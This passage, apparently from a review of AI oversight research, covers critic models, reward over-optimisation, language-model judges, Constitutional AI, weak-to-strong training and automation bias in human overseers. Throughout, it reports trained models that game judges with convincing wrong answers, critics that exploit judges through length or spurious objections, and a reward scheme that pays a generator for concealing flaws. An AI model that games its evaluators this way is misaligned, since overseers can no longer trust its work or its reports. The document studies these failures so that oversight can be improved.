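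Kim and colleagues tested how the sizes of the critic and reviser models affect revisions on 1,000 writing tasks. They first replaced a small critic with larger ones, keeping the initial response and the reviser the same. A judge rated the larger critics' comments as better, but the revisions didn't reliably improve. They then kept the critiques the same and replaced the reviser with larger ones, which followed the advice more faithfully and improved the responses more.

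This supports the idea that a stronger system makes better use of the same advice. But these were ordinary weaknesses in writing, and the experiment doesn't show that a small critic could spot a subtle error in work that only the larger model understood.

### What to reward a critic for

If a critic is rewarded whenever the generator's next attempt succeeds, it may get credit for a useless critique that a capable generator ignored while fixing the work itself. It may also get no reward for a correct critique because the generator failed to carry it out. The first problem probably gets worse as the generator becomes stronger.

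Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, read the task, the first response, the critique and the revision together. The judge scored the critique from 1 to 10 on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the response improved. Trained with this reward, an 8B critic improved the revised responses by 2.8 points. Rewarding only the final improvement led to a gain of 2.1 points, and rewarding only critique quality led to a gain of 1.9. Without critic training, gpt-oss-120B achieved a gain of 1.5 points as the critic, despite being about 15 times larger than the 8B model.

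Meng and colleagues tested a similar combination on websites, where they could measure both parts by running the page. Their critic reads the code without running it and says which requirements the page meets. Its accuracy score is

*D* = share of failed requirements it identifies + share of satisfied requirements it accepts − 1.

A critic that identifies 80% of the failures and accepts 90% of what works scores 0.7, while one that declares everything broken scores 0. The helpfulness score, *H*, is the average improvement in the page across three revisions that use the critique.

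For the first 15 training updates, Meng and colleagues rewarded only accuracy. After that, the reward was *H* + 0.2*D*. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B's revised websites scored on two benchmarks.

| Reward for the critic | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Accuracy first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

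The order seems to matter, perhaps because early in training a revision can succeed or fail for reasons mostly unrelated to the critique. But most of the differences on WebRise are small, and the results come from one model.

In this system, called WebLoop, the same model learns to write, criticise and revise together. Meng and colleagues also trained a version that revised without a critique. It scored 40.0 on WebRise and 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 41.5 and 38.9 for the full system. But most of the full system's advantage on WebGen-Bench came from its first drafts, which scored 34.2 with critique training and 22.6 without it. Revision then added 4.7 points with a critique and 4.1 without one. Learning to criticise websites may have taught the model to build better ones, so these results provide little evidence of how much an overseer's critique helps during revision.

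### Critics that keep up with the generator

A critic trained with one generator may give less useful advice to another. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same 8B critic, each with a different generator carrying out its advice. They then used each critic to produce revisions for training Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself raised the model's score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the critic trained with the smaller Qwen3-4B and 2.3 for the one trained with Llama 3.2 3B.

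So a critic can lose some of its value when the generator changes, but it keeps much of it. To avoid the loss, Kim and colleagues trained the critic on the current generator, trained the generator on the resulting revisions, and repeated this three times. The final generator scored 76.7, compared with 76.0 when they trained the critic only once. The difference is small, but human readers preferred the responses from the repeated procedure on 36 of 50 tasks and those from the single round of critic training on only 5.

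The critic and the generator were the same size throughout, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, judged which critiques to reward. An overseer of the most capable system available would have no stronger judge to learn from. Updating a critic keeps its advice relevant to the generator's current mistakes, but the training still requires a judge that can recognise those mistakes.

### Overseers that write the replacement

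The overseer can also make the repair itself. In *CriticGen*, by Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), the overseer first writes a set of criteria for the particular question and answer. For each criterion, it then gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason for the score, a specific suggestion and a revised answer. A suggestion might be to add a missing step before the conclusion.

Du and colleagues built this overseer from several small Qwen models, using about 1.2 million examples generated by GPT-5. GPT-5 also compared the revised answers with the originals, and rated 73% of the revisions by the Qwen2.5-7B version as better, 20% as equal and 7% as worse. Before training, the same model had improved 69% of answers and made 11% worse, so training increased improvements and reduced damage by about four percentage points each.

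In a test with a 4B model, explaining an answer's flaws before rewriting it led to better revisions. The version trained to give reasons and suggestions before rewriting improved 74% of answers, while a version trained only to rewrite improved 62%. Versions that left out just the reasons or just the suggestions did no better than the one that left out both. This suggests that an overseer that revises answers should write a critique first, even if nobody else will read it.

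The success rates probably overstate the overseer's ability. GPT-5 both supplied the training examples and judged the revisions, so it may have favoured revisions in its own style. It also judged each revision on a single criterion, so an answer that became clearer could count as improved even if the revision introduced a mistake that a different criterion would have caught.

The mix of answers matters even more. Du and colleagues wanted examples of every quality level, so they included answers from weak models and asked GPT-5 to write answers for any missing level. Revision can't lower a score of 0 or raise a score of 5. A stronger system would produce more answers near the top of the scale, and the rate of damage among good answers could be much higher than the 7% across the whole mix.

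Weaker editors made more answers worse in the same test. Without special training, Mistral 7B worsened 27% of answers, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The overall rates combine answers from weak and strong authors, so they don't show whether a 7B editor can improve the work of a much stronger model.

A small model editing a larger model's work can have an advantage if it has information the larger model lacked. Kamoi and colleagues describe Self-Edit, in which a model with 110 million parameters rewrites programs by the far larger GPT-3. The editor is given the results of running each program on test cases. If a test shows that the program crashes on an empty list, even a modest model may be able to add the missing check. Such success is evidence for giving an editor test results, but it isn't a reason to expect the same editor to improve GPT-3's programs just by reading them.

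Test results can also show whether to use the editor's version. If the only check is the editor's own judgment, an editor that misunderstands a more capable author's work may well choose its own version.

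## What happens when the overseer's output is used for training

Developers can also use an overseer's output to train the system it checks. What the system learns depends on whether the overseer supplies a score, a comment or a rewritten answer.

### What each signal teaches

Suppose the system writes the careless file function that lets a program open `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, and the overseer returns a score. Training makes the system more likely to write drafts that scored above average and less likely to write the rest. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so the system has to discover by trial and error which line was at fault. But its highest-scoring draft can be better than anything the overseer could write. The danger is that training reinforces whatever raised the score, which might be a remark that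 the path check is secure.

It might take dozens of scores to reveal which folder gets past the check, but a comment can name it. The system uses the comment to write a new draft, and developers train it on that draft. If the comment describes a flaw that doesn't exist, the system may learn to change code that was already correct.

If the overseer rewrites a function in 60 tokens (words or word fragments), the system gets 60 training targets, one for each token. The system would have written most of these tokens anyway, and others reflect only the overseer's style. If the overseer's version mishandles paths containing two dots, the system learns that flaw too.

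### Scores that stop tracking quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was the first careful measurement of what happens when a model is optimised too far for an imperfect score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

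The gold score rose and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 3.2, so best-of-N approaches the harmful range slowly. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, although it also has to move further to gain or lose the same amount.

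Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model being trained mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This suggests that a more capable system doesn't automatically exploit its judge more, though they compared only two sizes.

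Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of rating data can support. In their simplified model,

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, *p* the share of possible answers relevant to a given request, and σ the spread in true quality. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. To double a gain that the data limits, developers would have to raise the number of useful comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted the results closely.

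### When scores only partly match the truth

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much a judge loses when its scores correlate only partly with true quality. Suppose both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ, and the judge picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers. Then

expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected maximum of *N* random draws,

measured in standard deviations above average. The reason is that each answer's quality splits into a part that the score predicts, which is ρ times the score, and an unrelated part. The judge selects on the score alone, so the unrelated part averages out to zero.

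The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picks an answer that is on average 0.88 above the mean, and would need about 2,900 answers to match a perfect judge with 16. A simpler formula for the number needed, *N*^(1/ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, is accurate only for enormous *N*. Here it gives 65,536, which is more than 20 times too many.

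This model predicts slower progress, but never the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Quality falls only if the judge's errors are worse among the answers it rates highest. Correlation was also a poor guide in practice. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the true quality of a judge's pick with that of the best answer available. In an artificial programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of the best quality when choosing among 4,096 programs. On real programming problems, a language model judge with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 74% when choosing among 32. Even a random pick scores above zero on this measure, so both percentages make the judges look better than they are. A calculation based on how well the judge ranked the answers predicted the 74% result to within about 4%.

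They also trained a small language model to write programs, using a deliberately simple scorer based on surface features of the code. In two of the runs, they updated the scorer every 25 training steps, using labels for 10% of the recent programs.

| Source of the reward | Reward in training | Reward from actually running the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer fitted once, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
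| Scorer updated with an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scorer updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the fixed scorer, the true reward reached 0.617 partway through training and then collapsed as the model settled on very short, useless programs. Updating the scorer regularly prevented most of the damage, and updates based on real test results worked better than updates based on an AI judge's opinion of the same amount of code. These figures come from one run of each kind, and with a better scorer the collapse would presumably have come later.

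### Training against language model judges

A language model judge can reason about a solution, which a simple scorer can't, but it still rewards convincing mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics against judges that had no reference answers. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance. With OLMo-2 1B, a small judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while the trained model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With one of the strongest judges, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% while accuracy stayed at 61%. That judge accepted a solution that was sound until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

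Better judges were fooled less. The capability gap between judge and model was a weaker predictor, though 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so Wang could say little about a judge weaker than the model in training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon exceeded it. When the judge's verdicts were the only reward, the model's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell.

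In another version, the model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. If the judge's votes gave the solution a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training with a reward based on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic offset this.

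The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every dispute by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. They note that such a limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Adding a critic to training therefore gives developers a second model to monitor.

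Another remedy is to have the judge write its own answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the verdicts. It had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. A panel of three models from different companies also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

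When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also used the judge's independent solutions as the reward, and in those runs the judge accepted no wrong answers. Accuracy didn't improve, but the reward no longer encouraged convincing mistakes.

This method relies on the judge being good at the task. If the judge accepts only exact matches with an answer it reached independently, its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. In the mathematics experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, far more than the restricted version it was checking. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A weak overseer of a strong system may have the same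 problem.

Having judges reason before they score doesn't remove the problem either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a stronger model's ratings. When judges scored without reasoning, the systems they trained soon earned lower ratings from the stronger model. When judges reasoned first, the stronger model's ratings rose, but the systems had learned to write text that deceived it. One of these systems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a judge half its size, also fooled the much stronger GPT-4.1, so a system doesn't have to be more capable than a judge to find the judge's weaknesses.

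A judge can apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was trained to meet a list of criteria when answering medical questions. Strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges of the same class without the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to meet the criteria at the expense of qualities the list didn't cover.

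### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used both rewriting and verdicts to train a harmless assistant. People wrote 16 short principles, and a model applied them in place of human ratings of harm.

In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The model did four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of about 183,000 requests. Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

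In the second phase, that model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. A reward model trained on these choices then scored answers during reinforcement learning. People who compared the assistants found those from the second phase considerably less harmful than those trained only on revisions.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to criticise its answer before rewriting it. For small models, the critique led to less harmful revisions. For large ones it made no noticeable difference, and the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated even when its revisions were good. This fits the later result from Du and colleagues, whose 4B editor did better when it explained the flaws first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier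 to follow. They used a reward model to score the revisions, and warn that high scores from such models are less reliable.

As usually happens when a model is trained on scores, too much training in the second phase made the assistant's answers worse. They became preachy and included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Judges that reasoned before choosing also gave near-certain verdicts, which pushed the assistant towards extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by recording every such verdict as a probability between 40% and 60%.

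The overseer in the first phase was the same model that wrote the answers, and it only had to recognise fairly obvious harm. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a less capable model could rewrite a stronger model's work.

### Does imitating a weaker overseer cap performance?

Suppose an overseer's rewritten answers are correct 70% of the time and the system's own answers 85% of the time. If the system learned to reproduce the rewrites exactly, its accuracy would drop to 70%. In practice, a strong model might learn what the overseer was trying to do without copying all its mistakes.

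Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. Perfect imitation would give zero.

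Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10% of it. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and larger students recovered less of it than smaller students with the same supervisor.

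The chess experiment by Burns and colleagues is probably the best guide to training on an overseer's rewrites, because the supervisor supplied a move instead of choosing between two labels. Training through a series of intermediate models helped in that experiment. But a single move is far simpler than a rewritten program or essay, and Burns and colleagues didn't test anything longer.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the performance gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the bad labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. Changing the training to reward students for trusting their own confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, for the largest student and the weakest supervisor. This change didn't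 help on every task, and it would be risky if the overseer needed to correct a belief the student held confidently.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. A student can outperform its teacher under certain assumptions, but the teacher's quality still limits the student, and too much training on the teacher's output does harm.

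Training a stronger system on a weaker overseer's rewrites can hold it back, though the rewrites don't strictly cap its performance. The effect grows as the system imitates them more closely. Developers can reduce it by having the overseer comment instead of rewrite, then training the system on its own revisions. The training examples then contain the stronger system's writing, but the overseer still influences which flaws the system fixes.

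### Training a verifier and a generator together

A critic rewarded based on ratings may learn to invent flaws. CTRL avoided this by rewarding critiques that led to working programs. McAleese and colleagues trained their code critic on human ratings, so they had programmers hide bugs in model-written code and then rank critiques of it. This meant the raters knew of at least one real flaw in each program. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques, which tended to cover more of the real problems, were also more likely to include imaginary ones.

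Mathematical proofs pose the same problem, since there is often no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing problems that didn't exist.

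They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the verifier's score. The verifier's reward for accurate scoring was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

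The generator had a different fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The verifier scores the proof. The generator's self-assessment gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the verifier's, and the meta-verifier checks the reasons given in the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when those reasons get full marks.

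| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure is better than hiding it, and repairing the proof before submitting it is better still. But the generator's reward is for agreeing with the verifier, so if the generator notices a flaw that the verifier misses, it earns 1.00 by not reporting it and at most 0.76 by reporting that the proof fails.

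After training, the generator could improve its proofs over several rounds using its own assessments. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

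The verifier also improved during training, unlike the fixed judges in the experiments by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues. As the generator's mistakes became subtler, the system checked each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier confirm any reported flaws, which is easier than finding them. If enough checks supported the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

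The verifier and generator came from the same family of models and had similar ability, so the results don't show that a much weaker verifier could reliably check the generator's proofs. The labelling method also treats a proof as correct if no check finds a real flaw. Repeated checks help when a verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If it can't detect the flaw at all, every check will pass, and the next verifier will be trained to accept the flawed proof.

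## Experiments with human overseers

People often have to decide how far to trust an AI overseer while relying on its comments. These comments can improve their judgement by pointing out something they missed, or replace it by giving them an answer to copy. Copying an AI that is usually right also raises average scores, so people's scores when the AI is wrong are more revealing.

### A critic for code reviewers

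McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of AI help on real training work, using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they built to critique code. CriticGPT's skill is now far out of date, but the experiment still shows how people use a critic. The participants were contractors who rated code for ChatGPT's training and had a median of five years' Python experience.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on contractors' rankings of critiques of code with planted bugs. To keep the bugs subtle, the contractors ran an existing critic on the code and looked for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

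CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues report that, for naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's, so it isn't clear which comparison is right. A contractor had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so the test left out any that people tend to miss.

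In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, and OpenAI reports that other contractors preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time. But the assisted critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People mainly contributed by judging CriticGPT's comments and deleting some of them. The resulting critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those people wrote without it.

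CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have believed CriticGPT when it reported problems that didn't exist.

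### People who know the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help for people judging an AI system's answers. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. They knew the model was usually right. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion.

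Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who always accepted the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and only 72 of the 192 participants got it right, fewer than the 96 expected from coin tosses. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the discussion. In 40 others, the participant caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. Stronger models contradict themselves less, so questioning them this way will probably become less useful.

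The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same fields, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also saw GPT-4's list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The list may have been too poor to help, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

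People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's reasoning. For example, if GPT-4 described a legal rule correctly but misapplied it, someone who looked up the rule would find that GPT-4 had described it correctly.

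Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI help holds good researchers back, but seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own score.

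### Why an earlier experiment looked better

These results are worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants outperformed both the model and unaided people in 2022. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

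Recchia and colleagues suggest that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If people had instead succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to have helped. Suppose someone using the simpler strategy knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. That person would score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%, without evaluating the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows.

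The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions may lead to longer conversations, and the pattern didn't appear in the reading comprehension half of the experiment. Still, the possibility is a good reason to compare any form of oversight with simply accepting the AI's answer.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* notes that this loss was no longer clear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

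The combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The data don't show that human overseers should write alternatives instead of giving verdicts, even though creating something resembles writing an alternative and choosing among options resembles giving a verdict. The creation experiments measured how good the joint product was, and a person who improves an essay with AI help hasn't necessarily caught any mistakes in the AI's draft. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts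 that AI handles well. That explanation supports dividing the work between humans and AI, whichever role the overseer has.

The relative ability of people and the AI had a larger effect on their combined performance than the type of task did. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified birds correctly 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

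This is discouraging for oversight of systems that outperform people, but average accuracy isn't all that matters. An overseer who wrongly overrules ten harmless answers but stops a disastrous one may be well worth having, even though they lower the average.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds that such experiments have neglected how people learn, which makes it harder for people to adapt to working with AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

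### Dividing the work

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested one such division at Google DeepMind. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of judgements that agreed served as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

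On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the second gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

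The division depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which no person would check.

Jain and colleagues also compared different kinds of help on the 280 sentences. Without help, individuals were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone raised these figures to 79% and 64%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns of the same danger if an assistant "spoon-feeds" people a persuasive answer. In Jain's experiment, showing people the AI's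 arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because people ignored them.

In a later round, after practice, people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Help that suits beginners can therefore hinder them once they have more practice.

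Showing people a second option may not stop them from copying the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right but by only 5 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The gap didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

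### Answering before or after the AI

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer produces an alternative, even if people use it only for comparison. Answering first might protect against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

A wrong suggestion can make people's judgments much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, each shown with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82%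 and 46%.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine doctors' readings of brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced doctors called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. The share didn't change for very experienced doctors.

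A missed warning can be as harmful as a false one. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical radiologist detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated there was none. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. Similarly, when an AI overseer gives only a verdict, a mistaken "accept" may stop people from looking for errors.

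Evidence from outside AI suggests that the order in which people see information matters. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number seen earlier. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number and some background information, then estimated the true value. On average, their estimates moved 51% of the distance from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when the background came first.

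Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that making people decide before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance. But participants in both of Recchia's studies recorded an initial opinion and still followed the AI. Most had little reason to defend that opinion, since initial answers in the first study were barely better than chance. Answering first probably helps most when people are good at the task, which becomes less likely as the system they oversee gets stronger.

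Even trained people can get only reassurance from an AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then looked again with AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

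Telling people how sure the AI is may not solve the problem, though Dratsch has suggested it as one remedy, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Jain and colleagues found that showing a confidence score with a verdict led people to over-rely on the verdict, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing confidence.

Critiques can anchor people too. In a very small pilot in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This could be a coincidence, since the pilot used only one paper. But if sharing a critique does narrow opinions, agreement among four reviewers who used the same one is much weaker evidence than it seems.

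### Critiquing a critique

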